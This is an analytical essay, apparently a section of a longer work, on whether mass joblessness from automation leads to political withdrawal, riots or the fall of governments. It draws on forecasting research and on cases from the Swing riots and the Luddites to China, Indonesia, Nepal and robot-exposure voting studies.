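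Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani did a similar study of industrial robots from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and nearly four more per 100,000 women the same age. The number of robots in the country rose by about that much over the period, so these figures are roughly the national effect. Suicides rose among middle-aged men and overdoses among men of all ages. The researchers attributed about 12 per cent of the rise in overdose deaths among working-age adults to automation.

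Neither study measured riots, so neither shows that despair replaced revolt; the same county could have had more overdoses and more political anger. O'Brien and colleagues also found more homicides in some groups, so not all of the extra violence was self-inflicted. What people do after a layoff may depend on the options around them. Chinese competition was associated with more killings in Mexican towns where cartels were hiring, and with more overdoses in American counties where opioids were easy to get.

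### When a whole generation is out of work

Most of the modern evidence comes from times when most people had jobs. An unemployed person in a prosperous town may feel ashamed and blame herself, whereas someone whose whole street has lost work has more reason to blame the government and more people to organise with. If automation put a whole generation out of work at once, the unemployed might therefore revolt rather than withdraw.

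Some evidence suggests that the unemployed withdraw less from politics where unemployment is high. In a study of 26 European countries, summarised by the University of Oxford in *Previous unemployment influences voter turnout, says study* (2021), Leo Azzollini found that people with long spells of past unemployment were about 9 per cent less likely to vote. The gap was up to 13 per cent where unemployment was low and only 6 per cent in areas of mass unemployment. Similarly, in American elections from 1974 to 2014, the long-term unemployed voted at rates close to those of the employed when national unemployment was high, but hardly ever voted when it was low. *At which level does unemployment affect political trust?*, which covers 28 European countries, finds that the unemployed trust politicians and institutions less than other people do, but that the gap is smaller where regional unemployment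 is high.

In all three cases, mass unemployment made the jobless more like people with work in their political activity and distrust, but not more active or more distrustful than them. These findings suggest that withdrawal would weaken, but they do not show that revolt would replace it. Marienthal is evidence against the objection, since nearly the whole village was out of work together and most families were still resigned. Jahoda and colleagues warned, though, that they had seen only a short period of the village's history and that worsening conditions might still lead to revolt.

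Whether the unemployed rebel together seems to depend on politics as well as on how many of them there are. *Lower Class Insurgency and the Political Process*, a 1992 article on protest by unemployed Americans between 1890 and 1940, identifies a change in the political environment as the key to their mobilisation. After the 2008 financial crisis, the official unemployment rate for Black men neared 20 per cent but no city burned, as New Labor Forum's *Why No Fire This Time?* points out.

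Lazarsfeld wrote in 1971 that the early Nazi movement probably succeeded partly by taking large numbers of unemployed men into barracks and keeping them busy with paramilitary training. This doesn't contradict the finding that jobless voters preferred the Communists, because a paramilitary force needs far fewer members than a party needs voters. The storm troopers, the Nazis' street fighters, had somewhat more than 400,000 members in the summer of 1932, when more than five million Germans were registered as unemployed. Even if every storm trooper had been jobless, they would have made up less than a tenth of the unemployed.

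## When unrest brings down a government

The storm troopers were far fewer than Germany's millions of unemployed, yet they helped end its democracy. The danger joblessness poses to a government therefore depends not only on how the average jobless person behaves, but also on whether a small protest grows and how the government and its army respond.

### How a protest grows

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained crowd behavior using thresholds. A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 throws a stone unprompted, which sets off the person with a threshold of 1. Those two set off the next, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the stone-thrower,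 although the two crowds are almost identical.

Losing a job might lower a man's threshold, because he is angrier or has less to lose. In the crowd where the riot failed, a layoff that lowered one man's threshold from 2 to 1 would turn one rioter into 100, but fifty such layoffs might change nothing in a crowd where nobody would act first. This may be one reason studies of many countries find unstable links between unemployment and riots. It also makes the timing of an uprising very hard to forecast, since nobody can observe thresholds and people under a dictatorship have good reason to hide theirs.

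Organisations let a protest start large instead of growing one person at a time. A union that can promise 5,000 marchers also brings out people who would join a crowd of that size.

Unrest also spreads between towns. *Phase Transitions of Civil Unrest across Countries and Time* (Braha, 2023) describes a simulation in which stress slowly makes regions of a country susceptible to unrest, so that an outburst in one can spread to others. While susceptible regions are sparse, outbursts die out even if unrest spreads easily. Above a critical density, these regions form a connected cluster, and a single incident can set off unrest in most of the country. On this account, rising joblessness could have almost no visible effect for years before having a very large effect.

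Braha tested a related idea on newspaper records from 170 countries between 1946 and 2017. In 81 of those countries, the records best fitted a pattern of two alternating phases, one of low unrest and one of high. This support is limited because, as Braha accepts, other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. The records also count actions by rulers, such as purges and government crises, alongside riots and demonstrations.

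### The choices of rulers and soldiers

A government facing mass protests can concede or repress. In 2024 Kenya's president, William Ruto, withdrew a tax bill after protests against rising prices, youth unemployment and corruption, and stayed in office. Concessions satisfy some protesters but may show the rest that protest works. Repression makes protesting more dangerous, which should keep cautious people at home, but a police killing can bring out people who didn't care about the original complaint.

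Repression also requires soldiers and police who will carry it out, and each of them may refuse once enough others do. An officer who refuses to fire while everyone else obeys may face a court martial, but if half the army refuses, it is more dangerous to keep firing. An army can therefore seem loyal until shortly before it changes sides.

Joblessness may affect soldiers' loyalty mainly through the government's budget. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a student project, found that growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors of coups on their own. It suggests that a slump matters when it weakens the state, for example by leaving the government unable to pay its troops.

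### A short window for revolt

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have the best-known argument for why a slump might force rulers to give up power. In their model, a rich elite governs and a poor majority can revolt. A revolt destroys part of the economy, and the poor keep whatever is left. The poor have too much to lose from a revolt in good times, but they have less to lose in a slump, when factories are already idle.

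Suppose the economy produces 100 a year, of which the rich take 60 and the poor 40. In a normal year, a revolt would permanently destroy 70, leaving the poor with 30, so they stay quiet. In a slump, it would destroy only 50, leaving them with 50, so revolt becomes a credible threat. The rich could offer money, but once the slump ends and the threat disappears, nothing will make them keep paying. Over ten years, a revolt in the slump would give the poor 500. If the rich instead handed over the entire 100 this year and went back to paying 40 in the other nine, the poor would get 460. No single payment is enough, so the rich have to offer something they can't easily take back. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is why elites extended the vote. The English riots of 1830, which came shortly before parliamentary reform, are often used to test this argument.

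In their model, a lasting threat of revolt leads to regular payments to the poor and no change in who governs. Suppose the slump came back every second year. The rich could then pay the poor 60 in each slump year and 40 in each of the others, which adds up to 500 over ten years, and the poor would believe the promise because the threat would keep returning. Permanent joblessness is closer to this case than to a short recession, so the model suggests that rulers would offer income support before political rights. That holds only if jobless people can still organise, which is doubtful given how many of them withdraw from politics, and if their revolt would still hurt the rich once machines did the work.

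In the same model, a slump can also end a democracy, because an elite that wants to escape high taxes then has less to lose from a coup. Aleman and Yang found, in a study of how long regimes last, that mass political conflict endangers democracy once a country has introduced it, while a high level of development protects it. The model's main weakness is that it treats the poor as one actor who can decide to revolt. Granovetter's work on crowds shows that even 100 people can easily fail to act together, and coordinating 10 million is harder.

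### Forecasting a breakdown

In principle, forecasting models should show whether joblessness helps to predict the fall of a government. The most influential model comes from *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010), which the CIA funded through the Political Instability Task Force. The paper counts 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. An episode could be a civil war, a mass killing by the state or an "adverse regime change", meaning a sharp turn towards dictatorship or the collapse of the central state. Episodes began in only 1.9 per cent of country-years.

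Because the events are so rare, the researchers borrowed a method from medicine. They matched each of 117 usable cases with three stable countries from the same region and year, and compared their conditions two years before the trouble started. They tried a great many variables and kept four:

- the type of regime
- infant mortality
- armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries
- state discrimination against a minority

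With these four they correctly sorted more than 80 per cent of both the unstable and the stable cases.

Of the four predictors, regime type mattered most. The table gives the odds of instability for each type as a multiple of the odds in a full autocracy, such as North Korea, with the other three predictors held equal.

| Type of regime | Any instability | Civil war | Adverse regime change |
|---|---|---|---|
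| Partial autocracy | 6.4 | 7.0 | 17 |
| Partial democracy without factional politics | 6.2 | 2.7 (could be chance) | 13 |
| Partial democracy with factional politics | 37 | 29 | 157 |
| Full democracy | 2.7 (could be chance) | 1.7 (could be chance) | 3.5 (could be chance) |

Factional politics here means polarised blocs competing for national power without compromise, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup. The estimates are imprecise, and the 157 could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to over 1,000. Even so, if a full autocracy had a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, a factional partial democracy would have a risk of about 10 per cent. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the rating for factional politics partly reflects low-level violence, so the model might be using existing violence to predict further violence. Goldstone and colleagues then added separate measures of unrest to the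 model, and the effect of regime type did not shrink.

Despite its 80 per cent accuracy, the model is useful for choosing which countries to watch but poor at predicting which government will fall. In their toughest test, Goldstone and colleagues ranked all countries for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only data from earlier years. Of the 21 episodes that began in that decade, 18 started in countries ranked in the riskiest fifth. But that fifth contained 251 country-years, so an episode began in only about 7 per cent of them, compared with 0.3 per cent of country-years outside it.

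Unemployment is neither one of the four predictors nor on the published list of variables that added nothing to the model. That list includes recent economic growth, income per head, inflation, inequality and two measures of the youth bulge. Unemployment usually rises when growth falls, so it would probably have added little too. Patchy data would also have made it hard to test.

Still, this doesn't show that joblessness is harmless. Infant mortality partly reflects living standards, so the model includes economic conditions even though the researchers stress institutions. Joblessness might also work through politics. According to the table, a country that slid from full democracy into factional partial democracy would have about 14 times the odds of instability. If mass layoffs helped cause the slide, the added risk would appear in the model only as an effect of regime type. The data also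 end in 2003 and include no case of lasting joblessness in a rich economy, so they can't rule out that it would cause instability.

Newer work gives more reason for caution. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model was most accurate in the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it and much less accurate afterwards. They also found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 don't fully explain the decline. The causes of instability seem to change over time. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, built a simpler model from regime type, infant mortality and years since the last episode of instability. On a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1 and random guessing about 0.02, its one-year forecasts scored 0.108. The team considered only predictors with data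 for at least 85 per cent of country-years since 1950, a standard unemployment figures could hardly meet.

### The record of rich democracies

Democracy has almost never broken down in a rich country. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1975, the year before its army took power. In *Why Democracies Survive*, Brownlee and Miao (2022) updated the analysis with data from 1920 to 2019, leaving out income from oil and similar resources. They estimate that a democracy with an income of $5,000 per head has a 60 per cent chance of surviving for twenty years. At $20,000 the chance is 97 per cent, which implies a yearly risk of about one in 650. The main exception is Turkey, where income per head was about 70 per cent above Argentina's 1975 level when democracy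 failed between 2016 and 2018.

Crowds rarely bring a democracy down by themselves. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, classified how democracies had ended since the early 1800s. By the most common definition, military coups caused 44 per cent of breakdowns, elected leaders who dismantled the system from within caused 49 per cent, and foreign invasion caused the rest. Coups have become much rarer. If mass joblessness ended a rich democracy, it would most likely be through an elected leader who used riots, or the fear of them, to justify taking more power.

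How reassuring this record is depends on why wealth protects democracy. Germany had one of the world's most advanced economies when its democracy collapsed, and *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* argues that recent American political science has neglected this history. In absolute terms, though, Germans in 1933 were poorer than Argentines in 1975. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* objects that the link between income and democracy largely disappears when researchers compare each country with itself over time, which suggests that something in a country's history made it both rich and democratic. If so, falling incomes alone would not endanger an old democracy.

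Income per head is an average, so automation could raise it while many people lost their jobs. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, found that inequality is one of the strongest predictors of where democracy erodes, even in rich countries with long democratic histories. Goldstone and colleagues had found that inequality did not improve their predictions, but they were predicting outright breakdown and civil war, and erosion is slower and more common. Brownlee and Miao identified 30 democracies that backslid between 2000 and 2019, and 22 of them did not break down.

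Events since then make the historical odds less reassuring. The V-Dem Institute (2026), a Swedish research centre that rates democracies, cut its liberal democracy score for the United States by 24 per cent in one year, moving the country from 20th in the world to 51st. Of the ten countries it newly classed as backsliding, six were in Europe and North America, including Italy and the United Kingdom. None of these declines is a breakdown, and V-Dem attributes the American one to the concentration of power in the presidency, without mentioning unemployment. But Treisman's estimate that the risk in the United States was extremely low rested on the country's wealth and long democratic past, which did not prevent the fall in its score.

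### Mass layoffs in China

According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), 74 per cent of the world's people live in autocracies, where the record of rich democracies is no guide. China is the largest test case. Between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, its state firms shed roughly 30 million workers because they were losing money, and machines had little to do with it. The workers knew whom to blame, because the state had promised them those jobs for life. Many also lost their housing and medical care.

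Many laid-off workers in China protested. In March 2002 tens of thousands of former oil workers demonstrated in the northern city of Daqing over their severance terms. In Liaoyang, a declining industrial city, workers from several factories marched together to demand unpaid wages and pensions and accuse local officials of corruption. The government paid part of the money and jailed two of the leaders. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, who studied the region, found that most protests stayed within a single factory, and that workers typically appealed to the central government to make local officials keep their promises. Organisers who tried to link factories ran the greatest risk of prison.

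The government also expanded a minimum-income scheme called *dibao*, which tops up the incomes of poor households. The number of urban recipients rose from about 4 million in 2000 to more than 20 million in 2002. In *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), the political scientist Jennifer Pan argues that officials came to use the scheme to keep order as well as to relieve poverty. They steered payments to people they saw as likely troublemakers, such as former prisoners, which gave neighbourhood officials a reason to visit these people regularly and watch them. In an earlier experiment, Pan and two colleagues sent online requests for help with such benefits to more than 2,000 county governments. About a third replied to an ordinary request, and the share was around 10 percentage points higher when the writer hinted at collective action.

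Pan thinks the policy backfired. People who saw payments go to troublemakers while poorer neighbours got nothing grew resentful, and some learned to threaten unrest themselves. It is also hard to say how much *dibao* contributed to the calm, because the economy was growing by around 8 per cent a year or more and private firms were hiring. When exports collapsed in the winter of 2008, some 20 million migrant workers lost their jobs, and again the government survived. Many of them went home to villages where their families still farmed, which scattered them across the country, whereas laid-off office workers in a rich country would have no farm to return to.

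A slower shock in the mid-2010s shows the state's response in more detail. In *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown*, Campante, Chor and Li (2023) compared Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province, by how badly falling world demand hit the goods they made. They isolated the effect of demand with an instrumental variable built from each prefecture's mix of exports. Strikes rose significantly where exports slowed most. The central government then became more likely to replace the local party secretary, particularly where strikes had risen more than the slowdown would explain.

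According to Stanford SCCEI's research summary *How China's Political System Responds to Social Unrest in Economic Slowdowns*, local governments in the affected prefectures spent more on both public security and social programmes, and used the phrase "maintaining social stability" more often in their official reports. The incentives seem to have had the most effect on younger officials who still hoped for promotion. The evidence is better on how the state behaves than on the jobless, because workers whose employer has already replaced them cannot strike, and a strike index would miss them.

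### Indonesia in 1998

Indonesia had a comparable shock, but its government fell. President Suharto had governed for three decades when the Asian financial crisis reached the country in 1997. The rupiah lost most of its value, and the economy shrank by about 13 per cent in 1998. Early in May the government raised fuel prices sharply, and protests spread. On 12 May security forces shot dead four students at Trisakti University in Jakarta. More than a thousand people died in the three days of riots that followed, many in burning shopping centres. Mobs attacked ethnic Chinese Indonesians and their shops. Students occupied the grounds of parliament, and soldiers let them stay. Ministers deserted Suharto, and on 21 May he resigned.

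Official unemployment in Indonesia rose only slightly, from under 5 per cent in 1997 to about 5.5 per cent in 1998, because people who lost factory and building work went back to farming or sold things on the street. But real wages fell by around a third. Many Indonesians would have described the crisis as one of prices and corruption. The shootings drew in people who had not protested over price rises. Rioters largely attacked a minority that had not caused the crisis.

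China's government had money, and its elite stayed united. Indonesia's government was bankrupt, negotiating with the International Monetary Fund, and split over who should succeed its 76-year-old president. Those differences seem more important than the number of jobs lost, which was probably higher in China. Two cases can't show which difference was decisive, but they fit the forecasting research, in which the nature of the regime is a much stronger predictor than the state of the economy.

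### The youth protests of 2025

In 2025, protests by young people spread across several continents, and two governments fell. Nepal's government blocked most large social media platforms in early September. Police killed 19 people when crowds marched in protest, and the next day demonstrators burned the parliament building and Prime Minister KP Sharma Oli resigned. In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts began later that month, and by mid-October President Andry Rajoelina had fled and a colonel was in charge.

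GlobalMarkets' *Street fury a portent of global unrest if economies cannot generate jobs* describes the shortage of stable, well-paid work as the common cause of the unrest, if there is one. It cites the World Bank's forecast that 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will enter the workforce over the next decade, while those countries are on course to create only 400 million jobs. Other grievances triggered most of the protests. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reviewed protests in seven countries and lists youth unemployment among the complaints only in Kenya. People were angry about politicians' allowances in Indonesia, missing flood-relief money in the Philippines and spending on the 2030 World Cup in Morocco.

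Joblessness probably did make Nepal more susceptible. About one in five young Nepalis in the labour force was unemployed, and hundreds of thousands of people leave each year to work abroad. Protesters linked their own prospects to corruption by sharing pictures of politicians' children on expensive holidays. But work had been scarce in Nepal for years, so joblessness can't explain why the government fell when it did, in September 2025. Madagascar's official unemployment rate is only a few per cent, so no one could have foreseen the unrest there from that figure. The recent uprising most clearly about jobs took place in Bangladesh in 2024. It began when students objected to a quota that reserved 30 per cent of government posts for descendants of veterans of the war of independence. They resented the unfair distribution of scarce jobs, but their campaign became a revolt that drove out the prime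 minister, Sheikh Hasina, only after hundreds of protesters were killed.

The Atlantic Council also found that all seven countries have young populations and do worse than their neighbours on some measure of income, health or education, and that six of them protect political rights better than their regions do on average. People there can organise and have reasons to complain. The comparison is weak because it starts from countries where protests happened. The council names Honduras and Côte d'Ivoire as countries with a similar profile that had not had such a movement, and nobody has counted how many others there are.

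In the council's view, Nepal and Madagascar differed from the other five in that their armies let the protesters win. Nepal's soldiers did little to defend the government and then hosted the talks on its replacement. In Madagascar, an elite unit that had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009 refused orders to fire on the crowds and then joined them. In both countries, the people who had started the protests soon lost influence. By November 2025, young Malagasy were complaining that a career politician had become head of the National Assembly, and protest leaders in Nepal said the interim government was shutting them out.

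## Earlier cases in which machines took the work

The best-known cases of workers attacking the technology that displaced them come from England in the early nineteenth century, when labourers smashed machines and burned barns. Studies of later technologies, from electric motors to industrial robots, have mostly examined strikes and voting. Machines had little to do with the mass layoffs in China or the uprisings of 2025.

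### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1816, bands of textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England broke machines, usually at night, and sent letters in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Their complaints differed by trade. Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, destroyed the shearing frames that did the same job with far fewer people. Lancashire handloom weavers attacked mills that had installed power looms. But the knitters around Nottingham, where the attacks began, worked on a type of frame that was two centuries old. They objected to employers who used it to make cheap, shoddy stockings and hired untrained workers at low pay.

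In April 1812 the defenders of Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire fatally shot two Luddite attackers, and later that month Luddites murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. Parliament had already made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent some 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued in 2015 that the role of workers' fear of machines in these attacks and in the later Swing riots "has been greatly exaggerated". That seems right for the Nottingham knitters. War with France had also cut exports and made bread expensive, which hurt all three trades. The argument is less convincing for the croppers, because machines largely wiped out their trade. Economists have tested it with data for the Swing riots.

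### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

English farm labourers threshed grain by hand, beating it loose from its husks with a flail. They did this mostly in winter, when farms had little other work, and it brought in up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and after 1810 the machines became cheap and reliable enough to spread. Each worker could thresh about five times as much grain with a horse-driven machine as by hand, and about ten times as much with a water-driven one. Women and boys could do much of the remaining work.

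The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830. Within two years there were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting, attacks on officials and threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing". Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Almost all the violence was against property, and the writer Naomi Clifford counts only one death. After the army put down the riots, the courts tried nearly 2,000 people and sentenced 252 to death, of whom 19 were hanged.

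Only some of this was clearly political violence. Rioters who drove out the overseers in charge of poor relief were attacking local government, but burning a farmer's haystack to get higher wages is closer to a violent labour dispute. The rioters had no national organisation and no agreed political programme. A royal commission that looked into the causes in 1834 attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment, and the rest to agitators or beer shops.

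Labourers had other reasons to riot in 1830. Harvests had been poor, the summer was unusually wet, Irish migrants were competing for work, and news was arriving of revolutions in France and Belgium. To separate the effect of machines from these, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 9,674 parishes, the smallest units of local government in England and Wales. No register of threshing machines existed, so they searched 60 regional newspapers published between January 1800 and July 1830 for advertisements of farms for sale or rent, which often mentioned a threshing machine. They found 549 advertisements that did, from 466 parishes, and added the machines named in Board of Agriculture surveys.

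The chance of at least one riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent in parishes without one. Since only about one parish in twenty had a recorded machine, roughly nine in ten of the parishes where riots occurred had no recorded machine. Many of these probably had machines that nobody advertised, but labourers could also riot over a machine in the next village, or for reasons unrelated to machines.

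The machines seem to have put people out of work. Across 574 parishes, unemployment was on average 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and each recorded machine widened that gap by about two points. Caprettini and Voth's *Rage against the Machines* reports winter unemployment of 7.6 per cent where machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere, but an appendix shows that these figures are actually the gaps between winter and summer unemployment. Winter unemployment itself averaged 12.8 per cent.

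An increase of two unemployed men in every hundred is small compared with a doubling in the chance of a riot. The unemployment figures may understate the harm because they come from an inquiry held after the riots, when hundreds of machines had already been destroyed. They also leave out men who still had some work but earned less because of the machines.

### How many riots each machine caused

Caprettini and Voth first made a simple comparison that controlled for population density, the share of workers in farming, distance from the first riot and regional differences. Each additional machine was associated with 0.35 more riots. This estimate could be misleading if farmers kept machines out of places where they expected trouble, or if something else led to both machines and riots.

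They therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Early machines were worth buying only for wheat, because oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soil, since heavy clay held too much water and was hard to work, so a parish with heavy soil had less reason to buy a machine. Heavy soil should not have affected riots in any other way, provided that heavy-soil and light-soil parishes were otherwise alike. On the available evidence they were, with similar population densities, shares of farm workers, spending on poor relief and amounts of unrest before 1830.

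Caprettini and Voth's estimates imply that 1,000 parishes with only heavy soil would have 33 fewer recorded machines and 214 fewer riots than 1,000 parishes with only light soil. Dividing 214 by 33 gives about 6.5 riots per machine (6.6 with unrounded figures), some 19 times the plain estimate.

Caprettini and Voth attribute the difference to faults in the plain estimate. Fear of riots discouraged some farmers from saving labour. One in Oxfordshire had so many men needing work that he set them to dig with spades instead of using a plough. Most machines also never appeared in newspaper advertisements. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in an advertisement for one. Many parishes that seemed to have no machine therefore had one, which shrinks the contrast between the two groups.

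If newspapers recorded only one machine in nine everywhere, as they did in the parishes where rioters attacked machines, the plain estimate would be too low by a factor of about two, which isn't enough to explain a 19-fold gap. But the instrumented estimate would also be too high. The difference between heavy-soil and light-soil parishes would be about 300 machines instead of 33, and 214 riots divided by 300 machines is about 0.7 riots per machine. Doubling the plain estimate also gives about 0.7. The two methods then roughly agree, and most of the apparent gap comes from counting riots per advertised machine instead of per real one.

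Even so, the instrumented result is probably too large. Newspapers and surveys recorded about 600 machines, which at 6.6 riots each would have caused about 3,900 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. The total would be the same if there were nine times as many machines, each with a ninth of the effect. Some of the excess may be chance, because the data are compatible with anything from about 3 to 10 riots per recorded machine. Light soil may also have encouraged riots in other ways, for instance if large wheat farms paid lower wages or hired men for shorter periods. The check against earlier unrest can't rule this out, because riots were so rare before 1830 that a difference between the two kinds of parish would have been hard to see.

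The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. According to the appendix, the effect of machines would be indistinguishable from zero only if soil's other influences accounted for about three-quarters of its link with riots. An earlier version of the research, summarised in the policy brief *Rage against the machines* (2018), also found that machines led to riots, using the suitability of land for wheat and the availability of water power as instruments instead. So Mokyr and his colleagues appear to be wrong about the Swing riots, although the evidence doesn't show that machines mattered more than hunger or low pay.

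### Factories nearby and lost commons

The effect of machines varied widely from place to place. The table gives the appendix's estimates made without the instrument, which is too weak to use on parts of the sample. These estimates are useful for comparing groups of parishes, but each probably understates the true effect.

| Group | Extra riots for each recorded machine |
|---|---|
| All parishes, all riots | 0.35 |
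| All parishes, attacks on threshing machines only | 0.09 |
| All parishes, every other kind of riot | 0.27 |
| Parishes far from a manufacturing town | 0.46 |
| Parishes near a manufacturing town | 0.18 |
| Parishes where landowners had enclosed much common land | 0.56 |
| Parishes where they had enclosed little | 0.16 (could be chance) |

About three-quarters of the extra riots had some target other than a threshing machine, so a count of attacks on machines alone would leave out most of the extra violence.

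In parishes close to a factory town, labourers who lost their winter work could move there, and each machine was associated with far fewer riots. Distance from industry may not fully explain the difference, because the parishes far from factory towns were mostly in the south, where farms and wages differed in many ways from those in the north. But the pattern is what one would expect if displaced workers riot less when they can find other jobs.

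Enclosure worked in the opposite direction. Landowners fenced off common land where labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep, so families came to depend entirely on wages. Losing the winter wage to a machine left them with almost nothing. The enclosure figures are for whole districts, so every parish in a district has the same value, but the contrast in the table is large. The 2018 brief also reports tentative evidence that machines led to less unrest in parishes with more generous poor relief.

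### What the rioters achieved

Machine-breaking may have deterred mechanisation, at least locally. In the 2017 version of their paper, Caprettini and Voth report that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas affected by the riots. Their 2018 brief adds that farmers there avoided other new machines as well as threshers, and that patenting was higher in parishes further from the riots, which had not been true before 1830. Fear may have kept farmers from buying machines, but these areas also had plenty of cheap labour, so machines would have saved them less money. The 2020 article omits the finding that adoption and patenting slowed, so that finding deserves less weight than the link between machines and riots.

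The riots may also have affected national politics. Before 1832 at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, and large industrial cities such as Manchester had no members of parliament. The Whigs, the party that favoured limited reform, formed a government in November 1830, at the peak of the riots. Their reform bill passed a critical vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. They then called an election and won a solid majority. The House of Lords rejected the bill and more unrest broke out in the cities before the Great Reform Act was passed in June 1832.

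In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Aidt and Franck tested whether the riots helped the Whigs win in 1831. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the results with earlier elections. Each extra riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by the Whigs and their radical allies. The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which was held before almost all of them. This suggests that riots were not simply more common in places that already favoured reform.

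Aidt and Franck conclude that the riots explain about half of the rise in the reformers' share of seats, from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. Their own figures support about a third. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at 0.47 points per riot that accounts for about 4.5 points of the 13.7-point rise. They get a higher figure by using the 5.2-point gap between the constituencies with the most riots and those with the fewest, but even that is only 38 per cent of the rise.

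They also made estimates two to five times as big, which would account for the reformers' entire gain. One set used travel time from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where by their account the riots began, as an instrument, because the riots had spread along the roads. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that these estimates are bigger than the plain ones because the method assumed that each riot had the same effect in every constituency. Saiegh concludes that the evidence supports neither the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill nor the claim that fear of revolution drove people to vote Whig. This is a serious objection to the larger estimates, but the riots may still have shifted a few seats.

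In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, Aidt and Franck themselves found that the rural riots had no influence on how members of parliament voted when the reformers won by 302 to 301. Violence in the cities had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more. Some members also voted for reform because their counties stood to gain seats. With a majority of one, almost any of these influences could have been decisive, so the finding that each was large enough to change the result is weak evidence of their relative importance.

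The farm labourers who had rioted gained no vote from the 1832 Reform Act. It roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population, by adding property owners and better-off tenants. The case is therefore weak support for Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that the rich share power to prevent a revolt by the poor. At most, the riots helped to persuade existing voters to share power with the middle class.

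### Electric motors in Sweden

Electricity replaced muscle power in Swedish workshops, sawmills and farms in the early twentieth century. *More Power to the People*, by Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, examines whether this led to conflict. The study covers 2,487 parishes between 1900 and 1920, according to a working paper by Enflo and colleagues. It uses nearness to large hydropower plants as an instrument for electrification, because the first power lines ran out from the plants regardless of local economic conditions.

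Strikes became more common after electricity arrived. But the strikers were mostly demanding more from employers instead of resisting cuts, and strikes were most common in industries that wanted more workers. The 2019 version of the paper concludes that electrification "did not result in rebellions driven by technological anxiety". Workers seem to have struck because the new technology had made them harder to replace.

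This is nearly the opposite of what happened in the English wheat counties, and the difference fits the finding about factory towns. A Swedish labourer who lost farm work to an electric motor could often look for a job in a growing industry nearby, or emigrate to America, as many Swedes still did. Those who emigrated would not appear in the strike records. Cheap power may also have attracted new factories, and a place with more factories will have more strikes even if nobody is angry about machines. The study is therefore good evidence that new technology can strengthen workers, but weaker evidence about what happened to those it displaced.

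Automation of the American telephone network took away jobs more abruptly. In the 1920s operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young women in American cities. AT&T then replaced operators with mechanical switching, one city at a time. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that operators who lost their jobs were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were more often in lower-paid jobs. Young women who entered the workforce afterwards did about as well as those before them, because offices and restaurants were hiring. The lasting harm to the operators did not lead to anything like the Swing riots. Cases like this are easy to overlook because historians of unrest tend to study places where people rioted.

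### Robots and the ballot box

Since the 1990s, industrial robots have displaced factory workers in rich democracies, where almost every adult can vote. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied elections in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used each voter's age, sex, education and region to estimate which jobs that person would probably have held before robots spread. They did not use current jobs because a former welder who now works in a shop would seem to face no threat from robots. To measure each voter's exposure to robots, they combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots.

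People who were more exposed on this measure were more likely to vote for the radical right. The link remained after the researchers allowed for other explanations, such as hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and exposure to globalisation. Exposed people also reported more economic distress and dissatisfaction with politics. The measure is a prediction about people like the respondent and does not record actual layoffs, so the result does not show that displaced workers moved to the right. It could equally reflect voters who still had jobs but feared losing them.

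In the United States, Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that areas with more exposure to robots gave more of their votes to Donald Trump in 2016. They calculated that if companies had adopted robots more slowly in the years before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency. Even a small effect could have done this, because Trump carried the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, and a shift of less than one percentage point would have changed the outcome. Many other small influences could also have been decisive.

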